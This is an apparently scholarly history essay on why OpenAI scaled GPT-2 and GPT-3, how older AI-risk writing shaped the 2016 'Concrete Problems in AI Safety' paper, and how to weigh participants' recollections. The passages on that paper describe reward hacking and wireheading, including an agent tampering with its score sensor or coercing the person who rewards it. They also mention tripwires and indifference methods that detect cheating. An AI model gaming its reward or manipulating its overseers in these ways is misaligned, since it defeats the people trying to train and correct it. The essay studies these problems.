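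So Amodei was finishing a colleague's sentence about why safety researchers liked language models. He may have meant that RLHF was the only reason from a safety point of view, although Kaplan had given a different reason a few seconds earlier.

It matters who said what, but the transcripts don't reliably identify the speakers. A machine-made transcript of the Anthropic video labels them with letters. The remark is clearly Amodei's, because the same speaker replies when somebody suggests that Dario recruited Kaplan. The forecasting reason probably came from Chris Olah, but the transcript uses the same letter for someone who joined OpenAI in 2016, when Olah was at Google. Somebody then answered "Correct," which the transcript attributes to Clark and a listener who posted the passage online attributed to Amodei. If the listener was right, Amodei accepted a second reason within seconds of saying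 that there was only one.

We shouldn't put much weight on a single word like "whole" here, because the founders were chatting among friends and another claim about influence in the same video has been disputed. Clark said that other companies had copied Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, "almost immediately". In the comments under *anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of notes on the video, a former member of a team that helped start such tests in 2022 doubted that any other company had a close copy. The commenter also wrote that the idea seemed to have come from that earlier team, but allowed that it might have come from Anthropic.

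### The language model that didn't work

Christiano's history of his own work, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gives some of the best support for Amodei. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford built a prototype of RLHF with a language model but decided not to scale it up. The prototype used an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. So safety researchers wanted to use human feedback on language about a year before OpenAI published GPT-1, and they had to wait for better models.

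But Christiano doesn't explain what was wrong with the prototype. The model may have been too small, or the LSTM may have been the wrong kind of network. Amodei told Patel that progress from scaling up an LSTM would have followed a different slope, because some things are very hard to represent without a transformer's ability to look far back in a text. If that was the problem in 2017, the researchers needed a new design at least as much as a bigger model.

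The failure also gave them a reason to want better language models, but it doesn't show that anyone built GPT-2 for them. Christiano describes GPT-2 as happening "in parallel" with his colleagues' work on human feedback. He and Irving would have been the main users of a model built to learn from human feedback, so we would expect him to say so if that had been GPT-2's whole purpose. The two projects were still close, since Radford, Amodei and Jeffrey Wu co-wrote both the GPT-2 paper and the 2019 paper on training it with human feedback.

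Christiano went further in a comment under his essay, writing that Radford had introduced generative pre-training, the initial training on raw text that gives GPT its name, "with no relationship to alignment". The claim helped his case against his critics, but he had worked with Radford on the prototype and was in a good position to know. Radford's own paper also supports the claim.

### What the researchers wrote in their papers

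Radford and three colleagues published GPT-1 in June 2018. They wanted to rely less on labelled examples, such as pairs of sentences that people have marked as contradicting each other, because these were scarce. They first trained a network on several thousand unpublished books, then adapted it to each task with few changes. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

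By February 2019, Radford, Amodei and four others had built GPT-2, a model about 13 times larger than GPT-1. They wrote in their paper that existing AI systems were narrow experts, and that they wanted one that could do many tasks without labelled examples for each.

In January 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues published a paper on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size, data and computing power to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. With enough data, they found that the loss was roughly proportional to

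*N*^(−0.076)

where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore cut its loss by about 5%. The researchers used these formulas to work out how best to spend a fixed computing budget. This is forecasting, and it fits the reason that Olah probably gave in the video. When he talked about "the scaling work", he may have meant research on how models improve with size, while Amodei was talking about building bigger ones.

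GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The aim was a model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, mentions human feedback in its discussion of the model's limitations. It predicts that simply making models better at predicting text will eventually stop helping, and lists learning an objective from humans as one promising way forward. Human feedback thus appears there as a possible remedy for the limits of scaling, whereas in 2024 Amodei, the paper's last author, presented scaling as the way to make human feedback work. He could have believed both, but the paper doesn't suggest the second.

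These researchers were willing to discuss safety publicly, although researchers don't put every motive in a paper and reviewers might have disliked a safety motive. Amodei and Christiano had cited *Superintelligence* in their 2017 paper on human feedback, and OpenAI had publicly held back the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse. When the researchers announced their results with human feedback on GPT-2 in September 2019, they said they wanted to bring safety methods closer to the general problem of machines talking to humans. That explains why they worked with a language model, but not why OpenAI had made the model so large.

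### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Karen Hao's fuller account in *Empire of AI* gives different reasons for scaling up to GPT-2 and to GPT-3. After GPT-1, OpenAI gave Radford more computing power because his idea looked worth pursuing. Meanwhile, Amodei wanted to use human feedback for more than simulated backflips, but found GPT-1 too limited. The two worked together, with Radford collecting a larger and more varied set of text and Amodei and other safety researchers training increasingly large models on it.

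In Hao's account, human feedback was a real reason for building GPT-2, but Radford had his own reason and had started first. As evidence for the feedback motive, she quotes Amodei telling her in 2019 that "we want" a model that people can give feedback on. She places the quotation before GPT-2 in the story. But OpenAI had finished the largest GPT-2 by February 2019, and Amodei was speaking in the present tense, so he may have been describing what he wanted from the next model.

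Hao reports that by the time of GPT-3, Amodei had come to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to artificial general intelligence. He proposed using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, to gain a lead over less careful developers. This is also a safety argument, though a disputed one, and it doesn't depend on human feedback.

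Other people at OpenAI had reasons that had little to do with safety. According to Hao, Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Money mattered as well. In April 2019, researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last holdout against Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Amodei can tell us why he wanted larger models, but the decisions to build them needed the support of people whose motives he could only infer.

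GPT-3 was also much larger than ordinary human feedback turned out to need. In 2020 OpenAI's team used human feedback to get good summaries from a model with 6.7 billion parameters, about a twenty-sixth of GPT-3's size. In the InstructGPT work two years later, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to answers from the full GPT-3 without it. Nobody could have known this in 2019, so it doesn't show that Amodei had some other motive. But the later success of RLHF on GPT-3 doesn't prove that RLHF needed a model that big.

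### Amodei's other accounts

Amodei has explained his interest in scaling many times. He discussed it with Hao, with the Future of Life Institute in March 2022, and with Patel in August 2023. That September he spoke to the investor Anjney Midha in front of a room of company founders, in an interview published as *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023). In late 2024, shortly before Anthropic released its video, he gave a long interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

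| Account | What he was explaining | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| Hao, 2019 | What OpenAI wanted from language models | People should be able to give the model feedback and discuss values with it |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2022 | Why a safety company trains large models | They are a laboratory for studying problems that future AI may have |
| Patel, August 2023 | When he saw that language was worth scaling | GPT-1 needed only small changes to do many tasks |
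| Patel, later in the same interview | Why safety research needs large models | Debate between two models works only if the models are good enough |
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | Why he was confident in scaling | GPT-2 began to translate after seeing five examples |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, late 2024 | The history of the scaling hypothesis | Bigger speech-recognition models kept improving, then GPT-1 did the same for language |
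| Anthropic, December 2024 | How the founders came to work together | Human feedback was the "whole reason" |

These accounts differ mostly because they address different questions. Patel, Midha and Fridman asked Amodei how he came to believe that scaling would work, while in the video he was explaining what scaling was for. Someone can believe, because of GPT-1, that larger models will be more capable, and also want more capable models so that human feedback will work. The two are compatible, and Amodei probably needed both.

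His audience and job had also changed by March 2022, when Anthropic was about a year old and he was telling safety-minded listeners why it trained large models. He compared the models to a computing cluster, infrastructure that researchers need before they can start on the interesting safety questions. He also gave a safety reason for scaling that has nothing to do with human feedback, which was to study sudden changes in what models can do. A model with five billion parameters always failed at adding three-digit numbers, he said, while one with a hundred billion got them right 70 or 80% of the time, and something similar might happen with more dangerous abilities.

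Eighteen months later Anthropic was selling its Claude models, and the founders in Midha's audience were possible customers. Amodei talked to them about translation and programming, and mentioned human feedback only as an older method he had helped invent. He returned to safety as a reason when Midha asked why a company that worried about AI was so good at scaling it. He replied that the best solutions to safety problems almost always involve AI itself.

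The second answer he gave Patel is the closest to the "whole reason" remark, and it may show how the remark took its final form. Amodei recalled that in 2018 he and his colleagues thought human feedback "isn't quite going to work", and that debate and amplification would take them further. They then found that the quality of the models limited attempts at debate. If that is what they thought in 2018, they wanted larger models for a whole family of methods, of which RLHF was the simplest. By 2024 RLHF was famous and debate was not, so it would have been natural for Amodei to name the method that had succeeded, whether as shorthand or because of hindsight bias.

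Amodei's dates are also a little uncertain. He told Fridman that language "clicked" for him in 2017, when he first saw the results from GPT-1, but Radford published GPT-1 in June 2018. Amodei worked at the same company as Radford and may have seen early results, or he may have been thinking of an LSTM that Radford had trained on Amazon reviews in 2017, which learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones without being taught to. He told Midha that the moment was GPT-2, in 2019, so he seems to remember at least two turning points.

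### Did the video confirm a rumour?

The listener who posted the passage online had once heard from an OpenAI employee that the company scaled up its language models partly to do RLHF on them. The listener hadn't been sure whether to believe this, and wrote that the video "seems to confirm it".

The rumour was that human feedback was *part* of the reason, so Amodei's remark goes well beyond the rumour it is supposed to confirm. The listener's summary of the video kept "partially" and dropped "whole", which made it more accurate than the remark. But a reader could easily conclude from the summary that two insiders had made the same claim.

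We also don't know whether the two sources were independent. The listener didn't say who the employee was, when they had worked at OpenAI or how they knew. Someone who had worked on human feedback there in 2018 would be a separate witness. But Amodei ran research at OpenAI until he left to start Anthropic, and an employee who joined in 2021 might have heard the story from his former colleagues, in which case the video only shows that the rumour came from him or from people close to him. Hao's 2019 quotation is valuable for its date, but it also comes from Amodei, so it doesn't add a second witness.

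Geoffrey Irving is a better second witness. In *The Infinity Machine*, he recalls that the team struggled and then decided to make the language models stronger, which is the sequence that Amodei's remark implies. Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019 and did not help found Anthropic, so he is less likely to be repeating a story that its founders have told one another. But he led the work on human feedback, so he saw scaling from that perspective. Someone on Radford's side of the project might remember safety researchers arriving to use a model that was getting larger anyway.

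The listener also suggested, more boldly, that the forecasting work might be "the most dramatic example ever of forecasting affecting the outcome". The speaker had said only that forecasting AI trends was one reason the team did the scaling work. The scaling laws may well have encouraged OpenAI and others to build larger models, but showing this would require evidence from the people who decided to build them.

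### One reason among several

Making human feedback work was probably one reason for scaling up some language models, but not the only one. There is no sign that it was a reason for GPT-1. For GPT-2, it was probably an important reason for Amodei, Irving and Christiano, and it brought safety researchers into a project that Radford had already begun. It may also have been one of Amodei's reasons for wanting GPT-3, but by then he had several others, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had their own reasons.

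Amodei did not make up the safety motive later to justify what he had done. Christiano's team tried human feedback on a language model in 2017. Amodei gave Hao much the same account in 2019, before GPT-3 or ChatGPT existed, though the word "whole" seems to have come later.

We can't tell from this evidence whether OpenAI would have built GPT-2 or GPT-3 without the safety team. Sutskever and Radford would probably have kept making models larger. But Amodei's team trained the large versions of GPT-2, and Hao describes him pressing for GPT-3 to be as big as possible while many colleagues doubted that it would work. Without Amodei and his team, the models might well have come later or been smaller. The most useful evidence would be documents from 2018 and 2019 that only insiders have seen. One is Amodei's long argument for computing power. Another is a memo in favour of scaling up language models.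 According to Hao, Irving brought it with him from OpenAI and circulated it at DeepMind soon after he joined in October 2019. If Irving argued in it that human feedback and debate needed stronger models, the memo would be a dated statement of that motive from someone other than Amodei.

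## Did older ideas about AI risk shape machine-learning safety research?

Amodei was working on safety before he joined OpenAI and pushed for larger language models. In June 2016, while he was at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, he and five others released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They knew both the machine-learning literature and the older writing about dangerous AI, so the paper is a good place to look for classical AI-risk ideas.

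The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. The authors describe five problems and illustrate them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: it can't ask a person about every object it might throw away.
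- Safe exploration: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The robot that closes its eyes resembles the paper-clip machine, but that doesn't show where the problem came from.

### Why did they write it?

In the conversation Anthropic filmed, Amodei said the paper began as a way to put off another project, which he had since forgotten. He and Chris Olah decided to write down some open problems. People usually discussed AI safety in an "abstruse, abstract way", he said, and the two of them wanted to connect it to the machine learning of the time.

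Another speaker, who must be Olah because no other co-founder wrote the paper, called it "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers didn't take safety seriously. He remembered the goal as collecting problems that people would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and finding credible authors at several institutions. He said he talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

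These accounts are compatible, since one is about how the paper started and the other about what it was for. The paper supports part of Olah's account. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they thank senior Google researchers, including Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado, as well as the Google Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work". Nothing in these acknowledgments suggests that Olah had needed to campaign for the paper, though the encouragement may have resulted from his campaign.

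Hindsight could have made the paper's political purpose seem larger than it was. Olah now thinks the paper didn't choose the right problems, but he still considers it important as an exercise in building consensus. His doubts about its content might lead him to remember it mainly as politics.

Amodei also explained the paper two months after its release, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies (*Transcript*, Conn, 2016). He said his interest in safety began with the brittleness of machine-learning systems. For example, a speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speech in quiet rooms would do very badly with accents or background noise. At Google, he had seen the company's photo software label Black people as gorillas. He then became interested in reinforcement learning, where a system acts on the world directly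 and mistakes can do more damage.

He named the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky as a second source. He had known it for some time and found it "quite thought provoking", but he thought researchers should stick for now to the kinds of systems people were already building. He saw a gap between Bostrom and Yudkowsky's far-sighted thinking and the scattered technical literature, and the paper was meant to fill it.

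This is better evidence than the video, partly because it is much earlier and partly because Amodei talked about speech recognition first, even though his audience would have liked to hear that Bostrom had inspired the paper. But he was still trying to win over machine-learning researchers, who would have preferred the account that began with speech recognition.

Conn gives some support to Olah's memory of how sceptical they were. She had watched all four White House AI symposia that summer and noticed that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

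The transcript contains one error that would lead a historian who relied on it to connect the wrong people. It places Christiano at Stanford and Steinhardt at OpenAI, but the paper lists Christiano at Berkeley and Steinhardt at Stanford. Amodei probably named each institution before the person, and the transcriber put the commas in the wrong places.

### What does the reference list show?

Olah's account changes how we should read the paper's 170 references, because people who want to persuade sceptics have a reason to leave out sources the sceptics don't respect.

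A missing citation is weaker evidence against influence when the source would be unwelcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher whom Yudkowsky had influenced would leave him out of such a paper 50% of the time, and a researcher he hadn't influenced would leave him out 90% of the time. The omission would then raise the odds that he had no influence by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5). In a forum post for sympathetic readers, an influenced author might leave him out 10% of the time, so the same omission would raise the odds ninefold (0.9 divided by 0.1).

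The paper cites both Bostrom and Yudkowsky. By a rough count, 25 of its references are to work on long-term AI safety or the theory of very general agents. Strategy may have affected where these citations appear and how the paper describes them more than whether they were included.

The authors cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* three times and a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky twice, always in the introduction or in a section on related efforts near the end. One of the Bostrom citations is for the "extreme scenarios" that they say nobody needs to invoke, because doing so can lead to needless speculation. In the later section, they put Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". They acknowledge that MIRI had studied several of the paper's topics, including wireheading (an agent tampering with its own reward), but "at a more philosophical level".

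*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presents some ideas without citing a source. It suggests making an agent indifferent to certain variables, so that it tries to earn reward without trying to change its reward function or manipulate people. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had proposed something very similar in a 2010 report called *Utility Indifference*. The paper cites that report in its survey of the institute's work, but not where it discusses the idea. It also recommends "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that reveal when an agent is trying to cheat. Bostrom had used the same word for a similar safeguard in *Superintelligence*, though the word is common enough that the paper's use of it could be independent.

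Omohundro, who argued that capable machines would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, is missing. His work may have been considered disreputable, or it may not have been needed, since the paper mentions the problem of shutting an agent down only briefly. We can't tell which from the list.

Influence can also be indirect. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" states that informal essays by Steinhardt and Christiano "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". Christiano could have passed on ideas from LessWrong that his coauthors never read there. They could then cite him honestly, and believe the citation was complete, but still leave out the earlier source.

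The paper's supporters described it differently to different readers in the week of its release. OpenAI called the problems "very practical" in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). Krakovna (2016) told the Future of Life Institute's readers in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to reduce risks from advanced AI, recommended the paper as a way to judge whether those risks were tractable. All three descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's would probably not guess that the paper had anything to do with Bostrom.

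### Which of the five problems are old?

The authors connect reward hacking to earlier work, calling it "a generalization of the wireheading problem". Wireheading is named after the idea of running a wire into the brain's pleasure centres. A game-playing agent might, for example, tamper with the sensor that counts its score. The authors add that if a person provides the reward, the agent could have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

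In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and his colleagues cite several theoretical papers on reward hacking. One of these, published in 2011 by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own perceptions so that it appears to receive a high reward without doing anything useful. Amodei and his colleagues propose building more realistic versions for experiments, and they thank Orseau for detailed feedback. This is clear evidence that they drew on the earlier work, because they proposed a use for a specific idea from it.

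But much of this literature came from theorists who studied idealised general agents, the tradition in which Legg and Leike had done their doctorates. These theorists overlapped with the people around Bostrom and Yudkowsky but were not the same group. The paper also cites Hibbard, whose plan for rewarding machines with human happiness Yudkowsky had attacked. The evidence therefore supports the claim that older ideas about AI risk shaped this work better than it supports the narrower claim that Yudkowsky and Bostrom did.

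The authors write that Armstrong had informally discussed a version of the side effects problem as "low impact agents", and they cite a 2012 LessWrong post in which he asked for help with the mathematics. The reference gives only his name, the title and the year, while the references to Christiano's and Steinhardt's essays include web addresses. This may be an oversight, or the authors may have preferred not to name the forum in a paper for sceptics.

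The technical discussion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also has something in common with Armstrong's work. A simple way to prevent side effects is to penalise an agent for every change in its surroundings, but the agent would then try to stop other people from changing anything. "Concrete Problems" therefore suggests comparing what happens when the agent acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Armstrong had similarly compared a world in which someone turns an AI on with one in which nobody does.

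*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), whose first author was Krakovna, cites both the 2016 paper and a later paper by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein on low-impact AI. It also thanks Armstrong for comments on drafts. Dated documents therefore trace work on side effects from a 2012 forum post to a 2020 machine-learning paper, with some of the same people involved throughout.

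According to a footnote, the scalable-oversight section draws heavily on one of Christiano's essays. The section anticipates later work on RLHF and also draws on ordinary machine learning, including a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton about systems that delegate tasks to subordinate systems.

Safe exploration and distributional shift have much weaker links to the classical AI-risk writers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems and refers readers to two existing reviews. Statisticians had worked on distributional shift for years, and some of the paper's authors had encountered it while training speech recognisers. Neither section cites Bostrom, Yudkowsky or MIRI. This omission is more informative than most, because the authors had plenty of respectable sources and no gap for an AI-risk writer to fill.

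### Stuart Russell's route

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is a good comparison because he was already prominent in mainstream AI when he took up the subject. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that by 2013 he was convinced that the consequences of superhuman AI were possibly the most important question facing humanity. He gave a talk about it that November at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so it can't have started his concern, although Bostrom's earlier papers might have.

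Russell's textbook shows that he had been thinking about the question for much longer. He and Peter Norvig included a section called "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Russell points this out in *Human Compatible*, and anyone can check it. The third edition, dated 2010, discusses work by Yudkowsky and Omohundro. At least one of the two men had therefore come across classical AI-risk ideas before 2013, though we can't tell which of them wrote the passage. (Norvig was also among those who gave detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*.)

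Russell's best-known technical contribution to alignment, inverse reinforcement learning, has a separate history. He proposed this method of inferring goals from behaviour in a 1998 paper, with examples about animals, such as foraging bees. He and his students only later turned the idea into the assistance games that Chan worked on.

The dates suggest that Russell already had the technique in 1998 and found a way to apply it to AI safety fifteen years later. A reader of *Human Compatible* who didn't know the 1998 paper could easily assume that he had invented the technique for that purpose. Yudkowsky and Bostrom may have contributed to his interest in using it for safety, but there's no sign that they helped develop it.

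Russell also draws on an older source than either of them, a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that if we use a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. *Concrete Problems* doesn't cite Wiener either. Citing him wouldn't have embarrassed anyone, so researchers evidently leave out early statements of an idea for ordinary reasons as well as strategic ones.

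### Altman's compliment

Founders of AI companies have also credited the classical writers with influencing them. The most quoted example is a post by Sam Altman from 3 February 2023, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai".

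Altman had a reason to exaggerate Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky had spent years warning people about AGI, and Smoking Robot describes Altman as firing back after Yudkowsky criticised him. Telling Yudkowsky that he had helped to cause what he feared most was a good way to annoy him. The remark could still be true, but there is less reason to believe it than there usually is when people credit someone else against their own interest.

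Altman was also better placed to know some of these things than others. He could speak first-hand about his own interest in AGI and the decision to start OpenAI. He had to guess to some extent about "many of us", and he was neither a founder of DeepMind nor its first funder. He also didn't explain how Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Perhaps Yudkowsky's arguments persuaded the founders, but he may also have mattered because he helped DeepMind, which they later wanted to compete with.

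Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, gives some support to the second explanation. She describes conversations between Altman and the investor Peter Thiel about DeepMind's progress. If those conversations helped lead to OpenAI, Yudkowsky could have affected its founding even if nobody there accepted any of his arguments.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* later quoted only the words "critical in the decision" from Altman's remark, as an example of Yudkowsky's importance. Without the accusation and the quarrel, the remark reads as a tribute. Because the article only repeats Altman, it isn't independent evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

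Two blog posts about the dangers of machine intelligence, which Altman published in early 2015, are better evidence. In them, he called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic, and he thanked Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, for reading drafts. This confirms that Altman knew the classical ideas and took them seriously months before he helped found OpenAI that December. But he praised Bostrom by name, so we can't tell from the posts whether Yudkowsky was as important as Altman later said.

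### What do Legg and Yudkowsky say?

Shane Legg gives a different source for his interest. He told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took the forecast seriously enough to begin a doctorate in 2003. The TIME profile doesn't mention Yudkowsky.

Legg gave the same forecast in 2011, when he answered Kruel's questions on LessWrong. That confirms that he didn't invent the date after AI took off, but not that he got it from Kurzweil. Hagey says that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders. If she means Legg, her account and his could both be right, because he told TIME where his forecast came from, not where he first encountered the idea that AGI could be dangerous. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, is a good place to look for what he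 had read.

TIME also reports that Legg came up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2002 without knowing that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, which shows that two people can come up with the same distinctive phrase independently.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that MIRI introduced Legg and Demis Hassabis to their first major funder at a conference it organised, and that they now regard such effects of MIRI's work "with ambivalence or regret". Altman made a much larger claim when he called Yudkowsky the greatest accelerator of AGI.

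Their regret is only partly a statement against interest. They're admitting that they helped build something they consider deadly, but the admission also places them at the start of one of the most important companies in AI. The introduction itself is easy to believe, because the account is specific, other people were present, and Hagey also reports that Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Thiel, though she may have got this partly from him.

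It is less clear how much the introduction mattered. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong review of the history of DeepMind, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was so contrarian, and that he had stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. An investor looking for contrarian ideas might have found DeepMind anyway. But Hagey describes Yudkowsky as a major influence on Thiel's early AI investments, so Yudkowsky may have been one reason Thiel was willing to consider such a company.

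### Four kinds of influence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was almost certainly written with knowledge of the older ideas about AI risk. Of its co-authors, Amodei said in 2016 that he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and Christiano had written on Yudkowsky's forum for years. The acknowledgements name Jessica Taylor of MIRI and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. According to the podcast episode *EP 7: The Scouts*, two leading researchers, Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, met Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom at a meeting in 2015. Sutskever later gave detailed feedback on the paper. We can't assume the same exposure among ordinary machine-learning researchers, because most of those Gates interviewed in 2022 had still not heard of AI alignment.

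"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names earlier work on reward hacking and side effects and builds on it, so the influence of older ideas about AI risk is well documented for those two problems. Those ideas plausibly also influenced its treatment of scalable oversight through Paul Christiano, a co-author. There is little sign that they influenced its treatment of safe exploration or distributional shift.

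The motives were mixed. Amodei talked first about unreliable software, but he also said that the stakes would rise as systems became more powerful. The second reason is close to the classical argument, although someone could reach it by watching the technology improve. The older writers may also have influenced the paper by giving its authors something to react against. In the Anthropic video, another co-founder recalled that when he asked in 2016 how to help with AI safety, some people told him he would need to be "super good at decision theory", the kind of mathematics MIRI favoured. He thought that probably wouldn't work. Amodei's complaint about abstract discussions suggests that he also wanted an alternative.

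Funding and personal connections are the clearest evidence of influence. The acknowledgements in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* state that a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano. Elon Musk had funded that grant programme with a $10 million donation in January 2015, five months after he publicly recommended *Superintelligence*. The timing is consistent with the book having prompted the donation, but doesn't prove it. Open Philanthropy disclosed that four of the paper's six authors were its "friends and technical advisors", and the paper thanks two Open Philanthropy staff, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, for helpful discussions. People worried about advanced AI were therefore funding some of this work and advising on it, even though the paper told machine-learning researchers that they needn't think about superintelligence.

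### Would machine-learning researchers have found these problems anyway?

There's a good case that machine-learning researchers would have noticed this problem without the older ideas about AI risk. Anyone who trains systems to maximise a score will eventually see one raise its score without doing the intended task. In the 2000s, for example, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit that kept time, and it produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Engineers at advertising companies had found that showing popular adverts in larger type made them more popular still, until clicks no longer measured which ones were useful. Economists had Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and his colleagues cite all three in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and none depends on Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

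Computer scientists had described even the general problem of side effects 18 years before Armstrong's post. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni imagined telling a software agent to free some disk space and finding that it had deleted irreplaceable files. They proposed instructions such as "don't disturb" to tell a planning program what to leave alone. *Concrete Problems* mentions their paper only near the end, as an early call for work on safety, so a reader who relied on the side-effects section would credit Armstrong with raising the issue.

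In a lecture, Wood-Thomas traced alignment to worries about an AI takeover, then added on the next slide that alignment "is a problem before this". A problem can be older than the field that studies it, and both can be older than the people the field regards as its founders.

However, researchers can find examples of a problem without recognising that they belong together. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still had to argue against treating reward hacking as a series of mistakes by individual designers. It also noted that side effects and reward hacking had received much less study than the problems that arise while a system is learning. Weld and Etzioni had called for a research programme on preventing harm more than twenty years earlier, but the paper still described these ideas as preliminary. If machine-learning researchers were certain to develop the subject without outside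 pressure, it's surprising that they took so long.

The authors' suggested answer is that people had neglected the problems because earlier systems were too simple to have them, since an agent must be fairly sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. As agents improved, more researchers would have run into the problems. This seems right for reward hacking, which interferes with getting a system to work at all. It's less convincing for side effects, because a company may not notice or pay for the damage its product does to other people.

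The best test would be to find researchers who developed a general account of these problems after 2010 without contact with the classical writers, their students or the organisations that funded them. By 2016 such researchers were already hard to find among people writing safety papers. This may mean that the older ideas were necessary, or only that people who cared about safety had all come into contact with one another.

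Machine-learning researchers were already studying safe exploration and distributional shift, and would very probably have done so even if nobody had been worrying about superintelligence. They would probably have reached reward hacking too, perhaps a few years later and under several different names. Without that worry, it is much less likely that someone at Google Brain would have gathered all five problems into one agenda in 2016, because the people who wrote, discussed and helped pay for the agenda had mostly met through their concern about superintelligence.

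## How should a participant's account be weighed?

Participants' accounts of RLHF, scaling and *Concrete Problems* go wrong in similar ways, so a historian can ask much the same questions about all of them, and it helps to ask these in a fixed order. Suppose a research team led by A, whose manager is B, drops one plan for another in 2018, and the new plan leads to a famous result. In 2026 B tells a podcast host, "I got them to change course."

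### Eight steps

1. State the exact claim. B's sentence could mean that he thought of the new plan, approved it, or only complained about the old one. Suppose we settle on "B, not A, proposed the new plan." We should write this down before looking for evidence, because otherwise proof that B attended the meeting will start to look like proof that he had the idea.
2. Date the event and the account. Here they are eight years apart, and B learned in between that the plan had worked.
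3. Ask what the speaker could observe. B knows what he said at the meeting, but not whether A had thought of the same plan the night before.
4. Identify what the speaker gains or loses. B gains credit. If the result later proved harmful, he would also take on some blame.
5. Look for earlier tellings. If B said in 2019 that "the team decided to switch", his part has grown since then. If he has always told it the same way, he may simply have repeated an early mistake.
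6. Find other witnesses and ask how they know. A colleague who was in the room can add something, but one who heard the story from B adds very little.
7. Find dated documents. It is best to decide in advance what ought to exist if the claim is true, such as a message from B before the meeting. If the team's messages from that month survive in full and B's proposal isn't in them, that counts against him. If most of them are lost, it hardly matters.
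8. Grade each part of the claim separately. We might end up confident that B wanted a change, unsure whether he proposed the new plan, and with no idea whether the team would have found it without him.

Few claims deserve all eight steps. If we only want to know whether B worked there in 2018, a staff list will do.

The steps can also favor different accounts. B's self-assessment for his 2018 bonus would be early and written down, but he would have had a strong reason to exaggerate. A's admission in 2026 that the plan was B's would be late and from memory, but it would reduce A's own credit. We have no general rule for which to prefer, but rough numbers can help us compare them.

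### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It needs a starting probability, called the prior, and two further estimates: how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first of these estimates by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

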